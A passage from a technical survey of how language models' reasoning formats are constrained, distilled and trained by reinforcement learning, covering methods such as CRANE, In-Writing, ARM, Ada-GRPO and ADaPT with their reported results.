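CRANE beat the free rationale by 2 to 10 points across nine models, partly because it produced fewer invalid formulas. For Qwen2.5 Math, 94% of formulas were valid under CRANE, compared with 82% after a free rationale. The reasoning models in the test were limited to 600 tokens, far fewer than they normally use, so the results are weak evidence of how they perform with full traces.

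CRANE also did best at translating English arguments into formal logic. With CRANE, Llama 3.1 8B got 46.3% right, compared with 39.4% under the ordinary grammar and 32.0% without a constraint. The ordinary grammar for this task already allowed reasoning in comments, which helps explain why it beat unconstrained output. CRANE needs access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

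### Starting the constraint late

Nguyen and colleagues' method, In-Writing, uses a simpler switch. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, such as an opening brace or the token that would normally end the response. The grammar then constrains the output until the required record is complete. In the yes-or-no example, the model could write its full rationale, starting with "Let's", and the grammar would restrict it to "Yes" or "No" only after the trigger.

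In one of their examples, the question is who Bob is dancing with after a series of partner swaps. LLaMA 3 8B concludes that it is Helga, then fills in the field with "A", Helga's letter in the list of options. The answer is right, but several of the swaps in the rationale are wrong. The constraint can correct the form of an answer, but it doesn't correct errors like these.

Compared with two-pass formatting, In-Writing raised LLaMA's accuracy from 74.7% to 77.9% on GSM8K and from 27% to 39% on Shuffled Objects, but lowered it from 70.1% to 69.1% on last letters. Gemma 2 9B had the largest gain, from 22.9% to 50.1%, on the medical diagnoses that the earlier parser had often missed. Much of the improvement therefore came from reading the answers correctly. The method added only 10 to 20 tokens to a response.

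Waiting for a trigger before applying the grammar constraint can fail if the trigger comes too early. When the prompt told Qwen3 8B to put its answer in braces, the model sometimes opened a brace before it had finished reasoning, and the grammar then forced it to answer. With one demonstration, this prompt lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 89.5% to 86.0%. Smaller models had the same problem when they used braces in their calculations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the end-of-response token as the only trigger, so that the model has to finish its rationale first. A model that gets stuck repeating itself might never reach that token, so they also recommend starting the constraint automatically once the free text reaches a set length.

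## Fine-tuning experiments

Fine-tuning on rationales changes a model's weights, and with them the way it reasons by default. Most experiments use distillation, in which one model (the teacher) writes rationales and another (the student), often a smaller one, learns to imitate them. Researchers usually keep only the rationales that reach the right answer. For a rationale of *n* tokens, training lowers this quantity:

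loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

Here *p*ₜ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's token at position *t*, given the question and the teacher's earlier tokens. The student learns to predict every token, whether a digit in a sum or the "wait" that begins a correction, so it picks up calculations and layout together. To separate the two, researchers alter one of them in the training data and train again.

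### Damaging the content or the structure

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* that distillation needs little data. Training on about 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 56.7%. To find out what a student model learns from such traces, the team collected 4,618 correct ones from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and trained the same student on copies damaged in different ways.

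In some copies, they damaged the content. They replaced digits with random ones, which can produce lines such as "1+1=3", or removed sentences containing "wait" and similar words. They also tried an equal number of traces that had reached wrong answers. In other copies, they damaged the structure. A language model divided each trace into steps, starting a new one wherever the trace backtracked, checked itself or changed direction. The researchers then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from traces about other problems, which they called insertion. They did not change the worked solution that followed each trace. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

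| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 56.7% |
| Intact | 66.3% |
| Wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits corrupted | 62.0% |
| All digits corrupted | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All steps inserted from other traces | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues concluded that structure matters and that the content of individual steps has little effect. The table does not support so sharp a contrast, since damaged content produced by far the lowest score. When every digit was random, the student lost nearly all its mathematical ability, including what it had before training.

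The drop from 62.0% to 2.7% is probably so sudden because the student can learn to write the right digit as long as it appears more often than any other. When 70% of the digits are random, the right digit still appears about 37% of the time, because 30% of the digits are untouched and a tenth of the replacements happen to be right. Any particular wrong digit appears only about 7% of the time. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, so the student can only learn to write random digits. If this explanation is correct, students can average out a lot of noise in the content but still need some of it to be correct.

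The structural changes also damaged content. If one step finds that *x* is 5 and the next puts 5 into an equation, deleting or moving the first step leaves the second without its input. Insertion can put a step about combinatorics into a geometry solution. After training on shuffled traces, the student began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. He et al. had found that models could still use a finished rationale with its sentences shuffled, but a model writing a rationale needs earlier results to build on.

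The two kinds of damage also have no common scale. When the researchers shuffled, deleted or replaced only a third of the steps, the averages were 62.3%, 62.3% and 63.7%, about the same as for wrong answers. Structural damage lowered the average much more than wrong answers did only when it affected at least two-thirds of the steps. Differences of a few points are also unreliable, since removing 20% of the "wait" sentences lowered the average to 62.3%, while removing 50% lowered it only to 65.9%. Most of the gap between right and wrong answers comes from three AIME problems.

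Deleting steps also changed the length of the responses. The student trained without any steps wrote about 500 to 600 tokens per response, compared with 3,600 to 13,000 after training on intact traces, which could account for much of its drop in performance. Shuffling made responses longer, so the shuffling results are better evidence that order matters.

### Keeping the information and changing the order

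In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to let companies show users a full reasoning trace without helping competitors train on it. They had a language model rewrite each trace while keeping almost all of its information. The model removed self-talk such as "Hmm" and moved each intermediate conclusion ahead of its working, as a textbook states a lemma before proving it.

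This order is easy for a person to read, but a student model that imitates it has to write each result before working it out. Average accuracy on four mathematics, coding and science benchmarks fell from 69.8% to 63.7% for a 32-billion-parameter student, and from 46.0% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The researchers did not test the two changes separately. Removing every "wait" sentence had lowered the score of Li and colleagues' student by only 3.3 points, which suggests that the order caused much of the harm. However, Ding and colleagues removed self-talk more thoroughly and found that students give such words unusually low probabilities. Unlikely tokens cause the largest changes to the weights, so removing them could alter training even though they carry little information.

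An experiment with another training method, on-policy self-distillation, also suggests that order has some value apart from content. In this method, the student writes its own attempts, and a copy of the same model that can see a reference solution supplies the training targets. *Shuffled OPSD* (2026) tested reference solutions from unrelated problems, which could not reveal the answer. Shuffling them still lowered average accuracy by 2.4, 0.7 and 1.6 points in models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Damage to relevant content cannot explain these small drops.

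### Learning from wrong answers

Later studies have mostly confirmed that rationales with wrong answers are useful for training. In the largest replication, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. This gave 22,222 rationales with correct answers and 25,778 with incorrect ones, and they trained separate student models on each set. Across the Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, students trained on the incorrect set reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the correct set. On general knowledge, science and coding, the two groups' average scores differed by about a point.

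Student models trained on wrong answers improved even on the problems used in training. Qwen3-4B-Base originally solved about 13% of its training problems, compared with 34.6% after training on incorrect rationales and 36.4% after training on correct ones. Memorising the wrong answers should have lowered its score. In another test, Yu and colleagues trained a student only on problems it could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts, and it improved about as much as it did with a random set of 3,000. They conclude that distillation mainly teaches a student to organise what it already knows into sustained reasoning.

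This supports only half of the claim that structure matters more than content, because the researchers never damaged the structure. The rationales averaged about 1,300 tokens, much shorter than typical reasoning traces. Hard problems produce more wrong answers, so the incorrect set probably contained more rationales about hard problems, which may have offset some of the errors' effect.

A wrong final answer is also a poor guide to the quality of the steps before it. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read ten rationales with wrong answers and ten with right answers from Gemma-2-27B. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of those with right answers were fundamentally flawed. In one of those four, the model used faulty reasoning to count the ways to choose a set of courses but still reached the correct total of nine.

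They then asked the same teacher for rationales that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with rationales that reached correct answers. As the share of flawed rationales rose from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B on 500 MATH problems fell from 23% to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8%. Before fine-tuning, the model had scored 12%. Content therefore matters by degree, since a student can learn from a rationale with one mistake but not from one that is wrong throughout.

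The correctness of the training answers mattered more on Countdown, where an answer has to match its target exactly, than on GSM8K. Three student models scored 34 to 38% on Countdown after training on right answers and 16 to 21% after training on wrong ones. On GSM8K, training on wrong answers led to slightly higher scores than training on right ones.

Incorrect rationales can be especially useful when there are few correct ones. Adding five times as many incorrect rationales to a set of only 512 correct ones raised the average accuracy of Yu and colleagues' smallest student from 20.4% to 26.4%, though this also made the training set six times as large. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, found that adding incorrect rationales improved performance on types of tasks absent from the training data. They suggest that the variety keeps the student from fitting the correct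 rationales too closely. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) also reports that students trained on unfiltered data did better than those trained only on correct answers.

### Detail, format and teacher

The experiments above mostly test how much a rationale can be damaged and still be useful. In *Unveiling the Key Factors for Distilling Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared ways of writing good rationales for small student models. The teachers were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 70B and human annotators. The seven students had between 560 million and 3 billion parameters, and the seven datasets covered mathematics and commonsense questions.

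To vary the detail, or granularity, the researchers had GPT-4o write each rationale at six levels. One problem is about a town of 684 people that grows by 25% and then loses 40% of its population. A terse rationale needs two calculations:

> 684 × 1.25 = 855. 855 × 0.60 = 513.

A detailed one works out each change separately:

> 684 × 0.25 = 171. 684 + 171 = 855. 855 × 0.4 = 342. 855 − 342 = 513.

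These are the results on GSM8K for three students, in percent, with level 6 the most detailed:

| Student | Answers only | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 9.3 | 59.6 | 62.3 | 62.6 | 63.5 | 62.3 | 61.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 8.2 | 49.7 | 52.4 | 53.4 | 52.7 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| BLOOM 3B | 4.6 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 22.5 | 20.9 |

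Including a rationale made by far the largest difference, and a moderate amount of detail added a few points. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger student models benefit from finer steps, while weaker ones do better with simpler rationales. The clearest support comes from BLOOM 3B, an older and weaker model, whose accuracy on the CommonsenseQA dataset fell from 57.4% to 51.6% as detail increased from level 1 to level 6. But the pattern is irregular. Gemma 2B did best at level 1 on one commonsense dataset and at level 5 on another, and repeated runs often differed by a point or more.

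The gain from more detailed rationales came from the extra steps, not from giving the student more tokens to compute with. The researchers tested this by padding level 1 rationales with filler until they were about as long as those at level 5. Gemma 2B scored 47.6% on GSM8K with the short rationales, 46.6% with the padded ones and 52.9% with the detailed ones.

Splitting a calculation into steps makes each part easier, because it depends on less, but it also gives the student more text to learn and more places to make a mistake. Once a student can reliably do a calculation in one step, splitting it further only adds text and chances for error. Chen and colleagues suggest that weak students also have too little capacity to learn from long explanations.

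To compare formats, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite its rationales in three other ways. The first broke the problem into subproblems, the second restated the question before answering it, and the third translated the reasoning into symbols. The researchers conclude that format has little effect on small students, but this is roughly true only of the first two, which mainly changed the structure. Restating the question raised every student's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, by 1 to 4 points. The symbolic format lowered all seven students' accuracy on GSM8K by 2 to 6 points, an effect as large as that of granularity, and cut BLOOM 3B's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 54.9% to 41.1%.

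A more accurate teacher did not always produce a better student, though stronger students gained more from stronger teachers. Human-written rationales were less effective than model-written ones in mathematics but more effective on StrategyQA. The student's ability mattered more than any of these choices. LLaMA 3.2 3B's average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 9.3% when trained on answers alone to 61.4% when trained on GPT-4o's rationales, while BLOOM 560M's rose only from 3.9% to 8.0%.

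### Rationales that suit the student

Human solutions may teach mathematics poorly because their wording is unfamiliar to the student model. Chandra and colleagues tested this by having Gemma-2-27B paraphrase human solutions without adding details. This raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MATH from 30% to 37%, compared with 34% when it was trained on the teacher's own correct rationales. The student also had a lower loss on model-written rationales at the start of training, which the researchers took as a sign that these were closer to what it would write itself. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) describes a method that goes further, building training traces by editing the student's own drafts.

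But the rationales that a student learns to predict most easily are not always the best ones. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems and kept only correct answers. Students reached a much lower loss on R1's traces, yet they did better on five benchmarks after training on those from gpt-oss:

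| Student | R1 traces | gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

The researchers attribute this to the structure of the reasoning. In R1's traces, 33% of the steps proposed a new approach, compared with 23% for gpt-oss, and R1 more often proposed two approaches in a row before working out either. The student models learned this pattern and sometimes returned to dead ends they had already explored.

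Two teachers differ in many ways, so selecting among one teacher's traces is a better test. Li, Xi and colleagues ranked R1's traces by the share of steps containing words such as "Perhaps" and "Alternatively", which signal branching. Training Qwen3-8B on the half with the lowest shares raised its average from 57.4% to 59.6%, while training on the half with the highest shares lowered it to 56.2%. Removing the longest 20% of traces instead lowered the average to 54.5%, so shorter traces don't explain the improvement. Frequent branching therefore seems to do some harm, but it accounts for only part of the gap between the teachers.

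### Cutting traces without breaking them

Deleting redundant steps should do little damage. When Li, Xi and colleagues deleted a random 10% of steps from the training traces, student models trained on gpt-oss traces lost more accuracy than those trained on R1 traces, and some of the R1-trained students improved. The effect of deleting steps therefore depends on how much the steps rely on one another.

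Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, got better results by deleting one block from the middle of each trace, about 20% of all tokens. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 73.5% to 75.2% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and from 65.8% to 67.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Students trained on only the beginning or only the end usually did worse than those trained on the full trace. The gains are small, but they count against the idea that any missing steps harm a student. The middle of a trace often contains repeated checks and abandoned attempts, while the beginning sets up the problem and the end consolidates the result.

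In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), student models learned to carry out tasks on websites. They completed 41.5% of the tasks after training with full rationales and 33.6% after training with none. Cutting each rationale off after 500 or 250 characters gave worse results than removing it, perhaps because the students learned to stop in the middle of a thought.

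### Choosing training rationales

A student model can adopt the structure of its teacher's reasoning traces almost completely. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B backtracked in every trace before fine-tuning, but in only 12.6% of traces after training on a set in which 10.6% contained backtracking. Further rounds of training on its own output barely changed this. A developer who chooses tidy traces for training may therefore also remove the student's habit of going back over its work.

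The best training loss may also depend on the layout of the rationales. Yu and colleagues compared the standard loss, −log *p* for each token, with a simpler one, −*p*. The standard loss gives each token 1/*p* times as much weight as the simpler loss does, so a token with a probability of 0.1 counts ten times as much. The simpler loss worked better on short rationales of about 400 tokens but much worse on traces of about 9,000. Long traces contain more tokens that are hard to predict, such as those where the reasoning changes direction or stops. After training on long traces with −*p*, two student models wrote more than 20,000 tokens per response on average, compared with 13,000 to 14,000 under the standard loss.

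Filtering rationales by final answer may be unnecessary if only the student's answers matter, but it is not strict enough if people will read the rationales. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) finds that distillation on medical questions improved the student's answers but made its written steps less accurate. The steps were worse even when the answer was right, so developers who select such rationales to train the next model can pass on errors that an answer check misses. Training only on valid rationales may not be enough either, since the small models that Puduppully and colleagues trained this way still wrote invalid ones on harder problems.

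## Training models to choose a format

A model trained on long traces writes long traces even for easy questions, which researchers call overthinking. *ARM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a common-sense test, a question about where a maid empties a trash can. A model trained to reason at length went through all five options, switched between "motel" and "alley", and chose "alley". Another model wrote that maids work in motels and answered correctly in three short sentences. A model trained only on short rationales can't switch to longer reasoning when a question is hard.

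Self-Discover prompted the model to choose a reasoning structure. Models can also be trained to make a similar choice. Researchers usually fine-tune a model on rationales in several formats, then use reinforcement learning to teach it when to use each one.

### Comparing answers within a group

Most of this work builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. One round of training goes as follows:

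1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight. They differ because it samples tokens at random.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward *r*, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how the answer did compared with the rest of its group: *A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.
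4. An update to the weights makes every token more likely in answers with a positive advantage, and less likely in answers with a negative one.

In GRPO, if six of eight answers to a question are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Older methods needed a second network to estimate how well the model should do, but GRPO uses the group mean instead. It also limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and penalises the model for drifting too far from where it started.

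GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in an answer, even though the first token may determine whether the model writes ten words or three thousand.

### How a model loses its other formats

ARM (Adaptive Reasoning Model) can respond in four formats: a direct answer, a short chain of thought, code, or a long chain of thought. Wu and colleagues taught it these formats using 10,800 algebra problems from a set collected by Ling and colleagues in 2017, pairing each problem with a solution in every format. GPT-4o wrote the code and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long chains of thought. ARM has no interpreter, so when it writes a program, it must also work out the program's output.

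Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on these solutions taught it the formats but not when to use them. It used each format about as often on easy tasks as on hard ones, and direct answers were the most common. On tasks of medium difficulty, only 35.2% of its direct answers were right.

Plain GRPO made the model more accurate, but within about ten training steps the model was using the long format for almost everything. Wu and colleagues call this format collapse. It can happen when, for example, a group of eight answers contains five long answers and one short answer that are right, and one code answer and one direct answer that are wrong. Ada-GRPO is ARM's modified version of GRPO.

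| Answers | GRPO reward | GRPO advantage | Ada-GRPO reward | Ada-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 long, right | 1 each | +0.58 each, +2.89 in all | 1.6 each | −0.17 each, −0.85 in all |
| 1 short, right | 1 | +0.58 | 8 | +2.54 |
| 1 code, wrong | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.85 |
| 1 direct, wrong | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.85 |

Under plain GRPO, the short answer did as well as any of the long ones, but the long format gets five times the total push because there are five of them. The next group will probably contain even more long answers. Once a format no longer turns up in the samples, it can't earn a reward, so it has no way back. (The totals leave out one detail, which is that GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer and so weakens the push on any single token of a long one.)

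Ada-GRPO multiplies each reward by a factor that is larger for rare formats:

α = 1 + (*G*/*F* − 1) × (1 + cos(π*t*/*T*)) / 2

*G* is the size of the group, *F* is the number of answers in it that use the same format, *t* is the current training step and *T* is the last one. At the first step, the factor is *G*/*F*, which is 8/5 = 1.6 for the long answers and 8/1 = 8 for the short one. Wrong answers still get a reward of 0, however rare their format. The mean reward is now 2 and the standard deviation is 2.37, so training strongly favors the short answer. The long answers fall slightly below the mean, so they become a little less likely even though they are correct.

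If only the long format could solve the question, the short answer would have been wrong too, and the only nonzero rewards would have been the five of 1.6. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels a factor shared by all the rewards, so the advantages would have been the same as in plain GRPO. Ada-GRPO therefore promotes a rare format only on questions where that format works, which teaches the model to choose a format based on the question.

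Halfway through training, the factors in the example have shrunk to 1.3 and 4.5, and by the last step both are 1. Without this decay, the model could keep choosing a less accurate format just because it was rare. Test accuracy also fluctuated more without the decay.

Format collapse also happens when models reason about images. *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) counters it with a similar fading bonus for rare formats. It also adds a small reward for a right answer in a concise format and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one, so the model gains most from a concise format when it is likely to be right.

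### What ARM saves

Wu and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning on 19,800 questions from CommonsenseQA, GSM8K and MATH. They then compared ARM with a model that had the same fine-tuning followed by plain GRPO. A marker at the start of the response can also force ARM to use a particular format. These are results for the 7-billion-parameter models, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

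| Test | Difficulty | Plain GRPO | ARM, own choice | ARM, always long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Easy | 83.1% (491) | 86.1% (136) | 84.0% (259) |
| GSM8K | Medium | 92.8% (739) | 89.2% (305) | 91.8% (426) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Medium | 64.3% (1,133) | 61.4% (401) | 66.9% (660) |
| MATH | Medium | 79.4% (1,410) | 73.9% (889) | 77.2% (1,220) |
| AIME 2025 | Hard | 16.7% (3,196) | 16.7% (3,253) | 20.0% (4,130) |
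| Average of all seven tests | | 73.2% (1,173) | 72.0% (766) | 74.5% (1,047) |

ARM saved the most tokens on easy questions and none on the AIME, as intended. Wu and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of less than 1 point, based on majority votes over eight answers. For single answers, the loss was 1.2 points at this size, 2.1 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 1.5 for the 14-billion one. Training took about half as long as with plain GRPO, because most of the time goes into generating answers and ARM's were shorter.

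The last column, where ARM was forced to use the long format, is a harder comparison. ARM did better there than the model trained with plain GRPO, so learning the other formats had not damaged its long reasoning. It also did better than when it chose its own format, on every test except CommonsenseQA. Letting ARM choose therefore reduced its tokens by 27% but lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points. That may be worthwhile for a company with many easy questions to answer, but the long format remains the more accurate default.

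ARM can also answer in all three quick formats and use the long one only if the answers disagree. This raised average accuracy to 75.2% but took 1,856 tokens per question, more than using the long format every time.

### Adding length to the reward

Ada-GRPO rewards formats for being rare, which is only an indirect way to save tokens. Xie, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *ARM2*, kept the bonus for rare formats and added a penalty for length. They multiply the reward for a right answer of length *l* by

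exp(−λ × (*l* − *l*ₘᵢₙ) / (*l*ₘₐₓ − *l*ₘᵢₙ))

where *l*ₘᵢₙ and *l*ₘₐₓ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. With their setting of λ = 0.5, the shortest answer keeps its full reward and the longest gets 61% of it. ARM2 can also read images, and it has a fifth format, in which an interpreter runs the model's code.

On six tests related to its training data, ARM2 averaged 51.2% accuracy with 394 tokens per response. The same starting model scored 51.8% with 1,392 tokens after plain GRPO, and 50.0% with 754 after training by ARM's method. When ARM2 was trained without the bonus for rare formats, the length penalty drove it to extremely short responses, averaging 159 tokens on the competition problems in MATH500, and accuracy fell on almost every test. A model can therefore collapse into short responses as well as long ones, depending on what the reward favours.

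Adding an interpreter raised the model's use of code on MATH500 from 22.8% to 52.6% of questions, and the accuracy of its code answers from 38.6% to 47.7%. A model can evidently learn that a format has become more useful.

Before any of this training, the model scored 60.8% on MATH500 with 561 tokens, while ARM2 scored 53.0% with 580. Much of ARM2's 70% token saving therefore comes from comparing it with a model whose responses GRPO had made very long. Plain GRPO also lowered the score, to 56.4%, so something in the shared training probably reduced accuracy. One possible cause is the fine-tuning stage, after which accuracy was only 24.4%.

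### Rewarding the choice by itself

A simpler way to prevent collapse is to fix the proportion of each format during training. *Adaptive Deep Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) instructs the model to write 16 answers to each question, half of them long and half short. If the accuracy of the short answers is above a threshold, a correct short answer gets a reward of 1.5 and a correct long one gets 1.0. If it is below, the rewards are swapped. Wrong answers get −1. *When2Think* (2026) similarly samples responses with and without a trace equally often.

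Wang and colleagues also added a separate training loss for the first token, because its influence is easily lost among the thousands that follow. In tests, which covered only mathematics, the resulting model used long reasoning on 39% of MATH-500 problems and on every problem from two recent AIME contests. It scored 89.2% on MATH-500 with 2,486 tokens, while a model fine-tuned on long rationales alone scored 91.2% with 3,631 tokens.

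Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ADaPT*, object to methods that apply one reward to the whole answer. If a short answer and a long one are both right and the short one earns more, training discourages every step of the long one, including steps the model will need on harder questions. The −0.17 in the example above is a small case of this. But once a model has chosen to reason at length, they argue, the later tokens can only affect whether the answer is right. They therefore reward the choice separately, on the first token:

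*r* = −[α(*Q* − γ) + (1 − α)(*Q* − *S*)]

*Q* is the accuracy of the quick answers in the group and *S* that of the slow ones. The first term compares *Q* with a fixed standard, γ, and the second compares it with *S*. Suppose that α and γ are both 0.5. If quick answers are right 7 times out of 8 and slow ones every time, the reward for starting to think is −0.125, so the model learns to answer quickly despite the small loss of accuracy. If quick answers are right 2 times out of 8 and slow ones 6, the reward is +0.375. The reward for all later tokens depends only on whether the answer is correct.

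| Method (7B models, seven tests) | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 63.3% | 1,540 |
| ARM | 61.7% | 1,131 |
| ADaPT, own choice | 62.7% | 1,031 |
| ADaPT, always slow | 63.7% | 1,569 |
| ADaPT, always quick | 57.9% | 423 |

ADaPT scored one point higher than ARM with slightly fewer tokens. It is less clear that protecting long reasoning caused the gain, because training had not harmed ARM's long reasoning either, at least in the tests by Wu and colleagues. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard competition problems, ADaPT scored 40.2% when forced to think and 35.8% when it could choose. The model still had the ability to get the higher score, so the drop came from its choice of format.

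In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) go further and train only the first token. In their template, the model starts a trace by writing one line break and skips it by writing two. They estimate that this needs about 2% of the training compute of earlier methods. Even before this training, the probability that a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave to two line breaks was a usable sign of a problem's difficulty. Skipping the trace for the 62 MATH500 problems where this probability was highest left overall accuracy at 83.8%, compared with 83.6% when the model always reasoned. Skipping it for 155 problems lowered accuracy to 82.2%.

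In these methods, a developer can also trade accuracy for speed without retraining the model, by adjusting the first-token probability threshold at which it starts to think.

### Choosing how much to reason

A model can switch formats partway through a response. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *QFFT, Question-Free Fine-Tuning for Adaptive Reasoning*, achieve this through fine-tuning alone, by deleting the questions from the training data. The student model sees only DeepSeek-R1's long traces, so it never learns to respond to a question with a long trace. It starts in its old, concise style and switches to checking and backtracking when something seems to go wrong. In one example, it works through a problem about walking speeds in numbered steps until a square root fails to come out as a whole number, then writes "Wait" and goes back over its equations.

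Deleting the questions from 1,000 training traces cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average response on GSM8K from about 1,700 tokens to 400, while accuracy went from 90.6% to 91.0%. On AIME 2025, the average response shrank from 17,700 tokens to 12,800, and accuracy went from 18.2% to 17.2%. The effect is fragile, since keeping the questions in 1% of the traces reduced the share of test problems the model answered in the short style from over half to 13%.

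Liu and colleagues also propose a score for adaptivity. They call a question easy if the model could solve it before fine-tuning, and count how often the fine-tuned model uses the short style on easy questions and the long style on hard ones. The score, based on a statistic called Cohen's kappa, is

(*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance. A model that always reasons at length scores 0, however many hard questions there are, and perfect choices score 1. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 1,000 traces gave 0.02 and question-free fine-tuning 0.35, which is a clear improvement but far from reliable.

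*Think in Blocks* (Zhu, Chen and Mao, 2025) trains a model to choose a number of reasoning blocks instead of choosing between short and long reasoning. The model, based on Qwen3-8B, reads the question, states how many blocks it will write, and then writes them, with zero meaning a direct answer. Fine-tuning on this format lowered accuracy on 1,000 DeepMath problems from 85.5% to 61.6%. Two further stages of training raised it to 85.3%, with correct answers 25% shorter than the original model's.

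A user can also override the number of blocks the model declares. Limiting the model to two blocks lowered accuracy to 77.9% but shortened correct answers by only 16%, presumably because the model put more into each block. Requiring at least seven lowered accuracy on easy problems from 92.0% to 74.2%, partly because the model sometimes found the answer early and then abandoned it as it kept reasoning. The model does not always write the number of blocks it declares, although training penalises the difference.

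*MORE* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines ARM's four formats with a target length range for each format and difficulty level. Training adjusts both the targets and the difficulty estimates as the model improves.

### What the model has learned to choose

In all of these methods, "adaptive" means that the model picks from options its designers gave it. No model in these studies invents a table, a proof outline or a new way of dividing up a problem to suit the task. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this more directly, with a model fine-tuned both to compute forwards from the given values and to work backwards from a known result. Reinforcement learning then quickly taught it which problems suit which strategy. The model succeeded because it had already learned both strategies, and it did not discover a new one.

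Designers also often decide in advance which format is a good choice. MORE's reward includes a table of how well each format suits each level of difficulty, which favours direct and short answers for easy tasks and code or long reasoning for hard ones. *Beacon* (2026), which deals with questions about images, gives correct answers that use code a smaller reward than those that don't, if the model could have answered correctly without code. These rules are sensible, but they train the model to follow the designers' preferences.

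The options are also less distinct in practice than in name. When Wu and colleagues forced ARM to use a short chain of thought, it wrote 33 tokens on CommonsenseQA and 2,010 on the AIME. ADaPT's quick mode averaged 1,201 tokens on AIME 2024. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) finds that when users switch thinking off in released models that allow it, they get a softened form of thinking instead of a direct answer. Training can blur the distinction further. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) finds that when a model gets reinforcement learning only in its non-thinking mode, much of the gain comes from thinking that leaks into that mode. A high score for quick answers may therefore mean that the model has moved its reasoning into them.

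There is a simple way to check whether a model chooses well. Suppose it tossed a weighted coin for every question to decide between a quicker format and a slower one. It would save tokens without any judgement, and its expected accuracy and length would both lie between those of the two formats. Since the papers on ARM and ADaPT report results for each forced format, one can calculate how accurate the best such coin would be at the same average length as the model's own choices:

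| Model and test | Own choice | Coin toss, same length | Always long |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARM, GSM8K | 89.2% | 89.1% | 91.8% |
| ARM, MATH | 73.9% | 73.6% | 77.2% |
| ARM, BIG-Bench Hard | 61.4% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| ADaPT, GSM8K | 90.8% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| ADaPT, MATH500 | 76.8% | 72.9% | 78.2% |
| ADaPT, MMLU-Pro | 48.5% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| ADaPT, OlympiadBench | 35.8% | 36.2% | 40.2% |

On GSM8K and MATH, ARM did no better than random choice. It wrote far more for the AIME than for CommonsenseQA, so it may have learned to recognise kinds of task without learning to tell easy problems from hard ones of the same kind. ADaPT beat random choice by about 4 points on GSM8K and MATH, which is good evidence that its choices depend on the individual question. Differences of about a point could be noise.

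### Unfamiliar kinds of task

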